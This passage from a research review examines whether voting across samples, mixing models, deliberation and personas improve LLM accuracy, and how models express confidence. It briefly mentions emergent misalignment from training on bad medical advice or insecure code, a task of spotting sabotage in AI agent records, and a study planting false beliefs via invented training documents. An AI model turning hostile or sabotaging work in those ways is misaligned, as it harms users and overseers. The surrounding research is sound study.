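These results conflict with Althoubi's less than they first appear to. After ordinary training for right answers, weighting the votes added 0.4 points, which is within Althoubi's range of average gains, about 0.2 to 0.6 points. Special training to improve confidence raised the gain to 1.5 points, but the other attempt to improve confidence made the weighted vote worse than the plain one. The model's accuracy also had more room to improve than in Althoubi's best cases. In all three rows, plain voting accounts for most of the improvement, about ten points.

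The large gains from plain voting in this table are also consistent with the 1.7% on Fermi problems. A wrong step in a mathematics problem can lead to many different answers, so the right answer can win the vote with a modest share of the samples. An estimate of watch exports has no exact answer for samples to converge on, and a wrong assumption about the size of the industry can make all the estimates too high or all too low.

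### Crowds of different models

More samples from the same model can't reveal a mistake it always makes, but another model might not make it. Fortuna and Bertalanič simulated 4,928 mixtures of two to five of their 15 models. The mixture of the five models closest in accuracy had 6.6% less error than the average of five teams, each made of copies of one of those models. Yet no mixture was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. A mixture's result depended far more on how accurate its members were than on how different their errors were.

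Models from different companies often make similar errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The errors of two models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. If we put 0.77 into the earlier formula, three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters.

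However, forecasting errors can be correlated without any shared misconception. Suppose two people forecast the chance of heads in a series of coin tosses, each independently choosing 40% or 60% at random. Both forecasts are too low when the coin lands heads and too high when it lands tails, so their errors have a correlation of 0.96. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias. Averaging their forecasts can't remove this bias, because all three err in the same direction.

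Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A majority vote of all 15 answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help. But the 15 models averaged 74.6%, and the vote beat 11 of them, so it would have helped anyone who didn't know which four were better.

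They also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this isn't good evidence for their claim that the group as a whole "knows" the answer. If 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one of them would be right on about 98.7% of the questions.

Tan and colleagues found much less overlap between models. A Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where a Qwen model made a self-consistent error. The two studies used different tests. The law questions had only three wrong options, so even models that guessed would often choose the same wrong answer. Tan and colleagues used open-ended questions and a Llama model five times as large as the Qwen model, and they counted an error as shared only if the Llama model repeated it in every sample.

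### Discussion between different models

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, tested groups that each consisted of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The models first answered alone, then exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree. They estimated the number of plastic disks in photographs of a jar, judged papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, looked for sabotage in records of an AI agent's work, and forecast results at the 2026 football World Cup.

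On all four tasks, the answer a group agreed on was more accurate than the average of its members' first answers. For the disks, the squared error on a logarithmic scale fell from 0.195 to 0.164. Showing the models one another's estimates without discussion also helped, but less. In the two tasks where the researchers also tested groups of three copies of one model, discussion did not improve on averaging. This agrees with the debates on Fermi problems, which were also between copies. Fortuna and Bertalanič drew no conclusion about debates between different models, because a software fault affected a third of their mixed teams.

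A single model beat the mixed groups in three of the four tasks. Gemini did so on the disks and the football, and Claude did so on the papers. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues argue that the groups are still useful, because the best model on one task was often among the weaker ones on another, and nobody could have known in advance which to trust.

### Why mixed crowds win some comparisons and lose others

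Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from whether they compare the crowd with its average member or its best member. For squared error, the diversity prediction theorem guarantees that an average estimate does at least as well as its members do on average. Beating the best member is much harder, because weaker models can pull the result away from a good answer.

| Study | Crowd | Against the average member | Against the best member |
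|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | mixtures of 2 to 5 models, averaged | usually better | never significantly better |
| Manrique and colleagues | vote of 15 models | better | worse |
| Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues | 3 models in discussion | better | worse on three tasks of four |
| Douven | 15 models with learned weights | better | better |

Douven's result is the exception in the table. The study asked 15 models to estimate the probability of events whose outcomes were decided after the models' training data ended. It scored the estimates with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

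On 94 questions, the plain average of the 15 models' forecasts scored 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50% (lower is better). Unlike the plain average, two other methods used the outcomes of 160 earlier questions to learn how to combine the forecasts. They scored 0.241 and 0.264, better than any single model. The simpler method, which scored 0.241, gave nine of the 15 models negative weights, so it lowered its forecast when those models raised theirs. This can turn a model's persistent mistakes into useful evidence, but the method scored only slightly better than always saying 50%, and it beat the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions.

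Douven concludes that the method benefited from models with unusual errors rather than from the most accurate ones. The size of a model's weight correlated at 0.48 with how independent its errors were, and hardly at all with its accuracy. With only 15 models, the 0.48 correlation could be due to chance.

Whether combining answers reduces error also depends on the direction of the models' errors. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate weights and prices from photographs. The median of the three models' answers at temperature 0 was more accurate than any single model, while sampling at higher temperatures gave no significant benefit. In one example, two models underestimated a person's weight and the third overestimated it, so the median was closer to the truth than any model's own estimate. On the Fermi problems, all 15 models had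 a positive overall bias in the main experiment, and averaging across models did not reduce it.

The choice between a mixed crowd and the best model also depends on whether anyone can identify the best model. In the Colombian law test, the models ranked in much the same order across areas of law, so a modest number of questions with known answers would probably have been enough to find a model that beat the vote. Someone asking one obscure question about an 1897 congress has no such test, and would probably learn more from a second model of similar quality than from another sample from the first. By Fortuna and Bertalanič's figures for Fermi problems, two samples from one model count as 1.05 independent answers, compared with 1.26 for one sample from each of two models.

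## Experiments that change the persona

Someone with access to only one model can still vary its replies by changing the persona. Experiments with personas test whether a persona changes what the network represents as true or only what it writes, and whether we can learn anything from ten personas that we couldn't learn from ten ordinary samples.

### Darwin and the aether

Historical figures suit the first question because we know roughly what they believed and where modern science disagrees. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play ten historical figures and five general types from past eras. Charles Darwin, for example, would have accepted the false claim that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether, but not the false claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. If playing Darwin gave a model something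 like his beliefs, it should start to treat the first claim as true but not the second.

The researchers used 120 claims of each kind per character, matched by topic. They put Llama 3.3 70B and a smaller Qwen model into character in four ways:

- a prompt that described the character
- up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without the name
- training on 300 answers in the character's voice
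- open character training, a longer procedure based on a written account of the character's worldview

For comparison, they also trained models on bad medical advice. Training on bad medical advice or insecure code can make a model hostile in general, an effect called emergent misalignment.

A probe trained on 1,600 true and false statements supplied the internal measure. On its scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. For the behavioural measures, the researchers made the model assert a false claim. They then either objected that many experts disagree, or asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama:

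| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Model stands by the claim | Model reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment (different false claims) | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

When only prompted to role-play, the model answered every question about name, birthplace and era in character. But prompting and training on in-character answers hardly changed how the network represented the false claims.

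Compared with using no persona, every method shifted the probe's scores in favor of claims the character would have accepted over matched claims the character would have rejected. Adding neutral facts, or facts shuffled from other characters' lives, did not have this effect.

The model's behaviour when challenged is more revealing. In an example from Sturgeon and colleagues, the model, playing Darwin, says that the aether fills all of space, then backs down when challenged because he is no physicist, as a modest Victorian might well have done. But after training on answers in character, the model stood by 65% of the true claims that its characters would have accepted and 14% of the false ones. A real Victorian would have had no reason to treat the two groups so differently, which suggests that modern knowledge affected when the character backed down.

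Open character training made Llama deny modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than before, and it also lowered the probe's scores for truths that the character's era had rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues think ordinary role-play selects a character the network already contains, while emergent misalignment changes the network's view of the world.

### What a probe can show

The probe's scores are harder to interpret than its two labels suggest. After the model was trained on in-character answers, false claims that the characters would have accepted scored 0.43, only 0.05 higher than before. If both figures are on the same scale, these claims were already more than a third of the way to "true" before any role-play. The probe may partly measure how plausible a sentence sounds, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. Its scores were somewhat related to the model's behaviour, since the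 model stood by about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of claims that scored one above.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger changes during role-play. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with each possible answer and applied a probe at the word "Yes" or "No". If φ is the probe's score, a⁺ the factual answer and a⁻ the other one, their measure is

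$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\varphi(q_i,a_i^+) - \varphi(q_i,a_i^-)\right]$$

A negative margin means that the probe scores the false answers as more factual overall.

In their first test, the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. The margin on unrelated science questions turned negative. The probe had apparently learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one, so it could appear to detect truth.

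Lampinen and colleagues then trained a probe on opposite-day examples as well, so that it had to identify the factual answer either way. This probe also failed when they replayed a conversation in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin stayed positive for general science but turned negative for questions about chakras. The model's own accuracy also fell from 78% to zero on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin switched back and forth with the speaker. A story on a similar theme, clearly presented as fiction, had much less effect.

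These changes conflict with the finding that role-play is shallow, but the experiments differ. Sturgeon and colleagues mostly set up a character and then tested isolated claims, while Lampinen and colleagues tested claims that the model had seemingly just been defending. The models and probes also differed, so we can't tell which difference matters.

A probe can show that a network's activity contains information that separates one set of statements from another, and that this information changes with context. Showing that the information means "true" in a new context, or that the network uses it to answer, takes further evidence. Suppose a probe marked Geneva as true while the model played the museum guide and Lyon as true while it played the historian. Each result might reflect the character's belief, or only which answer fits the script. Herrmann and Levinstein's test, in which researchers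 change the activity and check the output, could help to distinguish these two explanations. Lampinen and colleagues ran a similar test and found that the same intervention could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

### A false belief attributed to Qwen3

Darwin is an obvious role, but the assistant's own name may also be one. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes an attempt to separate what the network has learned from what it predicts its usual persona would believe. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 invented documents saying that Qwen3 believes a certain claim although the claim is false. One claim was that lipoic acid does not help a particular enzyme work. They then questioned the model under prompts that called it Qwen3, called it Claude, asked it to role-play Qwen3, or gave it no identity.

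If the network predicts what Qwen3 would say, it should assert the false claim as Qwen3 but not as Claude. If there is only the Qwen3 persona, which is helpful and has now learned that the claim is false, it should give the correct answer under any name.

The results fell between these predictions. For most harmless claims, the model repeated the error more often as Qwen3 than as Claude, and most often when told to role-play Qwen3. It was much less likely to adopt harmful errors, such as the claim that a toxic gas forms only at high temperatures. When the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training on them, the model accepted that Qwen3 held the false belief but didn't repeat the error itself. Written reasoning also weakened the effect. The false belief appeared within 500 training steps without it, but took more than 3,000 to reach the same level with it.

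In a second test, the researchers taught the model facts from 2025 and the claim that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024, so a Qwen3 persona shouldn't know those facts. The model declined to answer questions about them 17% of the time when told to role-play Qwen3, 5–6% when told that it was Qwen3, 2% as Claude, and never when given no identity.

The researchers had expected stronger effects and regard the result as mostly negative. They also note that "You are Qwen3" may work as an instruction to imitate the Qwen3 in the documents. A simpler explanation is that training linked the name to the false sentence, without the model predicting anyone's beliefs. Still, where the effect did appear, a reply given as Qwen3 was poor evidence of what the network had learned, because the same network corrected the error under another name.

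### Expert personas on questions of fact

A persona could also give access to knowledge that the default assistant doesn't use. If so, a prompt such as "You are an expert in the history of clockmaking" should raise accuracy.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks with checkable answers, with and without a persona. Expert personas did no significant harm on 78–100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Clear gains were less common. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the best cases, improved on 37% of tasks when it played an expert in the topic of each question. Gemma 2 27B did worse on 22% of tasks and better on 11% when it played an expert in a very narrow field.

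Adding only an irrelevant detail, such as a name or a favourite colour, also lowered accuracy, by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. The measure uses the worst of a group of irrelevant personas, so chance alone would tend to produce some drop, but it is unlikely to explain one this large.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, report a clearer loss of accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects, models scored 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a brief expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a small model correctly gave the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but got it wrong when it played a mathematics expert. Expert personas helped with style and format, and a "safety monitor" persona made models refuse more harmful requests. Since longer personas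 did more damage, prompt length may partly explain why Luz de Araujo and colleagues, whose personas were a few words long, found milder effects.

Hu and colleagues found that almost any persona improved reasoning, coding and science scores in models trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, whether or not the persona's expertise matched the task. They attribute this to the extra text in the prompt. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) describes personas' effects on accuracy in earlier work as often small, uneven and hard to predict.

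Personas may be better at hiding knowledge than at revealing it. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024), models' accuracy on MMLU rose with the persona's level of education, from high school to college to graduate school. A model that answers badly with a high-school persona and well with a graduate-school persona has the same knowledge in both cases. But the effect of education was inconsistent across tasks, so we can't assume that a less educated persona always performs worse.

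### Thirty-one readers of the same stories

Several personas together might be more accurate than the default even if no single persona is, provided they make different mistakes. Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, tested this with 31 personas. Eighteen were practitioners, such as a literary critic and a psychoanalyst, and thirteen were lay people, such as a taxi driver and a pirate. Each persona read one story and chose which of two others was more similar to it. Three models played every persona, and the researchers compared the choices with human judgments of 200 sets of stories.

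| | Average single persona | Vote of 31 personas |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 69.1% | 74.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9% | 74.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 57.0% | 60.8% |

A vote of all 93 combinations of persona and model was right 75.8% of the time. The researchers compare this with 67.7% for the best single persona, the tour guide, but that is its average over three models, one of them much weaker than the others. On Gemma alone, the tour guide scored 73.6%, and the schoolchild scored the same as a vote of all 31 personas. On 400 new sets of stories, the vote of all 93 combinations scored 70.25%.

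Individually, practitioners were slightly less accurate than lay people (71.0% against 71.7%), but their vote was slightly more accurate (76.0% against 75.3%). Their errors were also less correlated (0.39 against 0.46), which should make a vote more accurate when the voters are diverse. But each accuracy difference is 0.7 points, or between one and two of the 200 items. Choosing the best crowd didn't work either. Eight selected combinations scored 82.0% on the original items but only 70.5% on the new ones, almost the same as the full vote.

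The study lacks the comparisons we need most, with a model that has no persona and with a vote among 31 plain samples from the same model. Some or all of the gain might therefore come from voting rather than from the personas. The researchers ran each persona ten times per item at temperature 1 to measure consistency, but they did not compare ten runs of one persona with one run each of ten personas.

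In those runs, consistency was a better guide to accuracy than stated confidence. Within a persona, the share of runs that gave the most common answer had a mean correlation with accuracy of about 0.42 across items, compared with 0.07 for stated confidence. (The same appendix elsewhere gives 0.55 for the first figure.) The relation held for all 31 personas, which suggests that it depends mainly on how hard the item is. On any one model, the more consistent personas were not significantly more accurate than the others. A user can therefore use consistency to decide which of a persona's answers to doubt, but it doesn't help in choosing between personas.

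### Less noise and more bias

A persona can make replies agree without making the agreement more informative. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a hospital department of seven AI agents that discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. The agents' reports on each case were identical in every run. Only the prompts for the chair, who made the decision, and the chair's deputy changed. Each version of these prompts, including a neutral one with no persona, ran three times per case.

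| Chair | Decides to operate now | All three runs agree | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 57% | 50% of cases | 25% |
| Consultative | 52% | 40% | 25% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 85% | 81% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 90% | 86% |

The last column adjusts for how often each chair gives each decision. If an autocratic chair chose surgery independently in each run with probability 93.3%, regardless of the case, three runs would agree about 81% of the time (0.933³ + 0.067³). The observed 85% is only slightly higher. The neutral chair's runs agreed less often, but their agreement was 25 points above chance. A researcher who looked only at agreement would rate the avoidant chair as the most confident, although it nearly always postponed surgery for more tests.

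The steadier chairs can conceal uncertainty, as one case shows. A 75-year-old man had trouble walking, possibly because of compression in his neck or excess fluid in his brain. The neutral chair reached three different decisions in three runs. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation every time and never mentioned the fluid. The man's real doctors had also operated on his neck first, but his walking continued to worsen, and they later drained the fluid. The neutral chair's varying decisions better reflected how uncertain the case was.

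Bai and colleagues use "bias" to mean a shift away from the neutral chair, because they had no agreed set of right decisions. Such a shift can be an improvement. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate how relevant passages were to search queries, using ten personality prompts and a default with none. A disagreeable persona matched human ratings better than the default for every model and data set. In one typical case, agreement beyond chance rose from 0.275 to 0.308, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers suggest that training to please people makes models too generous, and that a blunter persona corrects for this. If so, the persona's bias would partly cancel one the model already had.

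Personality also changed the confidence that models stated. Careless personas were less overconfident when wrong, and scored better on a combined measure:

$$\text{HMR} = \frac{2R_O R_U}{R_O+R_U}$$

R_U is the average confidence in right answers, and R_O is 1 minus the average confidence in wrong ones. A model whose confidence is always 90% scores 0.18, while one whose confidence is always 50% scores 0.5, though neither model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A persona may therefore score higher only because its stated confidence is lower.

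Combining all eleven sets of ratings and confidences gave better results than the best single personality in most comparisons. For GPT-4o-mini with step-by-step instructions, agreement with human ratings rose from 0.343 to 0.371. But the combining program was trained on human ratings of 10% of the passages, while the single-personality ratings involved no such training. All the ratings came from temperature 0, so there were no repeated default samples to combine with the same program for comparison. The gain could come from the training, from having more ratings, or from the personalities.

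### Facts, values and the missing comparison

A literary critic and a pirate can disagree about which stories are alike without either being wrong, whereas if the museum guide names Geneva and the historian names Lyon, at least one of them is wrong. In the study of 31 personas, the feminist critic had the lowest average accuracy, and replies from other practitioners that used the word "female" matched the human judgments less often (57% against 67%). Upravitelev and colleagues note that these readings may be valid but missing from the answer key. The human judges agreed only modestly on these stories, which the task's organisers had chosen to be difficult.

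On a question of interpretation, the result of a vote depends on who votes. A crowd with ten more feminist critics might choose different stories, and no outside fact would show that either crowd was wrong. On a question of fact, researchers can check whether changing the crowd brought its answer closer to the truth. A model could give a single interpretation and state the point of view behind it, but reporting that interpretation as "70% likely to be correct" would suggest that there is a fact for the personas to discover.

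Many practical questions mix the two. For example, when to operate depends partly on how much risk is acceptable, and reasonable doctors disagree about that. The chairs' personas mainly changed the timing of surgery, and even the avoidant chair intended surgery in 88% of runs. But it judged surgery medically justified in only 53% of runs, compared with 93% for the neutral chair, so the persona also affected a judgment that depends heavily on the medical facts.

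There is some evidence that personas make a model's opinions more varied than sampling noise alone would. *More Is Not More* (2026) subtracts the variety due to noise, and personas still clearly increased diversity in all seven models tested. Most of the gain came from having any persona at all, and about 60 extra words of demographic detail added almost nothing. These results don't show whether personas help with facts, where the aim is to remove errors that all of a model's samples share.

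A direct test would have a model answer factual questions and compare four votes, all at the same temperature: 31 expert personas, 31 samples with no persona, 31 samples from one persona, and 31 personas that differ only in irrelevant details such as names. Luz de Araujo and colleagues showed that such details can change a model's answers, so the variety in the expert personas' answers might come from the wording of the prompts. If the expert personas beat the samples with no persona but not the personas with irrelevant differences, expertise would not explain the improvement.

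## Studies of what models say about their own uncertainty

Someone who asks a chatbot about the clockmakers usually reads only one reply, but that reply could still convey some of the spread, as in "probably Geneva, though it may have been Lyon". Researchers call confidence that a model states in words or numbers verbalised confidence. They usually judge it against accuracy, so answers given with 60% confidence should be right about 60% of the time. They can also judge it against the model's own answer distribution, in which case an answer should be given with 60% confidence when about 60% of the model's replies would agree with it. A match with the answer distribution is called faithful expression.

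A reply can meet one target and miss the other. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, always giving its most common sampled answer. On 50 of them, all its samples agree, and 80% of the answers it gives are right. On the other 50, 60% of its samples agree, and 40% of the answers it gives are right.

| What the model states | When all samples agree | When 60% agree | Calibration error | Average gap from its own spread |
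|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its agreement | 100% | 60% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Its accuracy on such questions | 80% | 40% | 0 | 0.2 |
| The same figure every time | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.2 |
| Complete certainty | 100% | 100% | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A model's stated confidence can match both the agreement among its samples and its accuracy only where the two are equal, as they nearly are for base models that answer directly. If a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, a statement of certainty is perfectly faithful to those samples even though the answer is wrong.

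### Hedges and the answer distribution

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned faithfulness into a score. They define the decisiveness of a claim as the probability a reader would give it after seeing only the reply. The model's confidence in the claim is the share of 20 fresh samples that don't contradict it. For a reply with one claim,

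$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - |\text{decisiveness} - \text{confidence}|$$

If the model answers "Geneva" without hedging and 40% of fresh samples name another city, decisiveness is about 1, confidence is 0.6 and faithfulness is 0.6. To compare models, the researchers averaged faithfulness so that every level of confidence counted equally, which gives a model that always sounds certain a score of 0.5.

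One study scored five Gemini and GPT models on how well their hedging matched the consistency of their answers to two sets of factual questions. The models scored between 0.52 and 0.57, because none of them hedged unless asked. Prompts that asked for hedging raised the best scores to 0.70 for Gemini Ultra and 0.63 for GPT-4. Even then, the models often hedged answers they gave consistently and failed to hedge answers that varied.

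A model can score above 0.5 even if its hedges don't vary with its confidence. One that always said "50% sure" would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75, higher than any model in the test. The weak correlation between decisiveness and confidence is therefore better evidence than the scores of how well hedges match confidence.

In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues argue that faithful expression is a more realistic goal than eliminating errors, because a model need only detect its own uncertainty, not whether its answer is true. On their reading, "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. Within a single conversation, the model cannot see its other sampled answers, so it can report how much they vary only if it can predict them. Nakkiran and colleagues' account of calibration has the same requirement, which models often fail to meet when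 an answer takes long reasoning.

### Three estimates of confidence in reasoning models

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, applied this idea to written reasoning. They divided each reasoning path into steps, had another model rate how decisive each step sounded, and compared the rating with three estimates of internal confidence:

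- The hidden-state estimate weights the token probabilities in a step by how the network's internal activity relates it to the previous step. It also carries doubt forward from earlier steps.
- The token-probability estimate measures how sharply the network favours its top choice over the next few candidates.
- The resampling estimate returns to the start of a step, draws ten new continuations and counts the share that agree with the original step.

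These are the averages for two models over five sets of problems in mathematics, science, law and other subjects:

| | Accuracy | Decisiveness | Hidden states | Token probabilities | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

QwQ appears more confident than DeepSeek when confidence is estimated from hidden states or resampling, but less confident when it is estimated from token probabilities. Across whole reasoning paths, the decisiveness of the wording had a correlation of 0.63 with the token-probability estimate but only 0.10 with the resampling estimate.

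The low figure for resampling doesn't quite show that the wording is unrelated to the answer distribution, because this estimate concerns single steps. All ten continuations might repeat "Geneva was a centre of watchmaking" even though fresh conversations would have led to Lyon. The figure for token probabilities may be high partly because they measure the choice of words, including the words that make a step sound sure.

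Gani and colleagues used a version of the 2024 score that covers only the range of confidence a model shows. The two models averaged 0.73–0.78 with the hidden-state and token-probability estimates and 0.66–0.67 with resampling, which the researchers describe as moderate. But if a model's confidence were spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.9, wording fixed at 0.75 would score higher, at about 0.93. The gaps also depend on how the researchers converted each estimate to a scale from 0 to 1, so the correlations are again more informative.

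On an exam of expert questions, the DeepSeek model was right 6% of the time. The wording of its steps had an average decisiveness of 0.68 and its internal estimates averaged between 0.65 and 0.73, so the two were close on average and both were far above the model's accuracy.

Training on reasoning can also change a model's tone without lowering its confidence. Gani and colleagues compared two small models with versions trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. On graduate-level science questions, decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46 in the Llama model and from 0.96 to 0.58 in the Qwen model, while confidence estimated from hidden states rose slightly in both. The models had apparently learned a hesitant style. The researchers didn't resample answers in this comparison, so they can't rule out that the answers also became more varied. Prompts that told reasoning models they were good at sensing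 their own confidence improved accuracy but left faithfulness almost unchanged.

### Summaries of the whole distribution

Even a faithful "60%" for Geneva leaves out the model's other possible answers, Lyon and Turin. *SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can describe all their likely answers in one reply, such as "most likely Geneva, but possibly Lyon or, less likely, Turin".

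To score such a summary, they hide one word in a fresh answer from the model and have a second model guess it twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading 50 real samples. If the summary carries the same information as the samples, the second model should give each possible word the same probability both times. The score is the average distance between the two sets of probabilities, so lower is better. In 93% of cases, a full summary scored better than one that left out some possibilities or details. The scores agreed with the majority of human raters about as well as individual raters agreed with one another.

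The table gives scores multiplied by 1,000:

| | Plain answer | Summary after reasoning | Summary of ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 96 | 85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 104 | 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 120 | 97 |
| QwQ 32B | 96 | 105 | 91 |

In all 20 models tested, a summary written without sampling was at most 2 points better than the plain answer, and often worse. The plain answer is hard to improve on because many questions have only one likely answer. Qwen2.5 72B gave the same answer every time on half of the questions, where listing alternatives can only mislead.

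The alternatives that models listed were only weakly related to their own sampled answers. Qwen2.5 72B's summary offered several possibilities on 85% of the questions where its answers differed, but also on two-thirds of those where they all agreed. The lists were still of some use to a reader, since they included the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the plain answer.

Models did better when ten sampled answers were pasted into the prompt for them to summarise. With these samples, Qwen2.5 72B's summaries scored 88 on one set of questions, compared with 90 for summaries that people wrote from samples. Models can therefore write a good summary but apparently can't work out what to put in it without seeing the samples. Training one model on 10,000 good summaries improved its scores on the training questions but not on new ones, so it had probably memorised the summaries.

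### Why stated numbers cluster near the top

Models can state their confidence more easily as a single number than as a list, but they tend to use very few numbers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten replies per mathematics question from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 50%, and wrong answers also had high stated confidence. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60–78 percentage points above accuracy and 25–60 points above the probability of the answer tokens. Stated confidence also depends on how the experimenter asks for it, although *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that this affected larger models less.

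On some tasks, a model's stated confidence is close to its consistency. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), seven models labelled tweets, and their stated confidence differed by only 7–10 points on average from the rate at which a second run gave the same label. But stated confidence was lower for all seven when they were given six tweets at once.

Rescaling stated confidence can reverse its apparent mismatch with other signs of confidence. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* compared the two after rescaling and found 90 cases in which only the stated figure was below 0.5 and 9 in which only the stated figure was above it. This ten-to-one ratio comes largely from the cutoff, because in most settings the rescaled figures never went above 0.5.

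Developers can reward a model for stating accurate confidence. A common reward subtracts (c − z)², where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Wang and colleagues show why this often disappoints. The model learns only from numbers it actually states, and the push towards or away from number i is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Here η is the number's logit, π is its current probability, u is its average reward and J is the average reward over all numbers. If a model outputs "40%" once in a thousand replies, training barely makes it more common, even if it would fit well. Training Qwen3-8B this way reduced its calibration error but didn't improve its AUROC. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

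### Training a model to state better numbers

Several remedies teach the model a suitable number for each reply. Suppose the congress did meet in Geneva, and six of ten training replies are right:

| Target confidence | Before reasoning | After "Geneva" | After "Lyon" or "Turin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finlay and colleagues | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues | – | 0.8 | 0.3 |

CALIBER, a method by Finlay and colleagues, rewards the model for matching two targets in each reply. The target before reasoning is the success rate across the group of ten replies. A separate reward for right answers stops the model from earning reward by being wrong with low confidence.

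In principle, marking each reply right or wrong would also teach the model to say 0.6 before it reasons, since six ones and four zeros average 0.6. The group rate mainly makes the feedback less noisy. The choice of target matters more after reasoning, because the group rate would reward 60% confidence in Turin. A seven-billion-parameter model trained this way had 52.5% less calibration error on mathematics than the best method with one stated number, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best. It also had the lowest calibration error on science and trivia questions unlike those in its training.

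Before the reward training, Wang and colleagues add a stage that uses their intermediate targets, each halfway between the group's success rate and the correctness of the single reply. They show the model equally many examples of each target value, so that it states low confidence often enough for later training to reinforce. They also train it to state low confidence after wrong answers without training it to imitate the wrong reasoning. Across 16 tests, the extra stage improved calibration and the ranking of answers for five methods of reward training.

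In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) had a small Gemma model answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, then trained it to state a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were right. The original plan left out questions on which the most common answer was wrong, so nearly all the remaining targets were high, and AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51. AUROC rose to 0.77 when Cacioli put those questions back, although this run was not part of the preregistered plan.

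The improved model gave its confidence as either 5% or 95% almost every time. Its answers were right 77% of the time at 95% confidence and 22% of the time at 5%, so its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones but remained badly calibrated. Its accuracy on trivia also fell from 57% to 50%. Cacioli describes the training as compressing ten samples into one report and gives an AUROC of 0.999 for those samples. But that signal comes from counting right answers, which requires an answer key, so repeated sampling alone couldn't provide it.

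All three methods train a model to state its chance of being right. If the congress had met in Lyon, CALIBER's target before reasoning would be 0.3, even though 60% of the replies name Geneva. A model needs a different kind of training to indicate to users how its other replies would read. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes training a model on replies whose hedges match how much its own samples agree.

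### Combining several stated confidences

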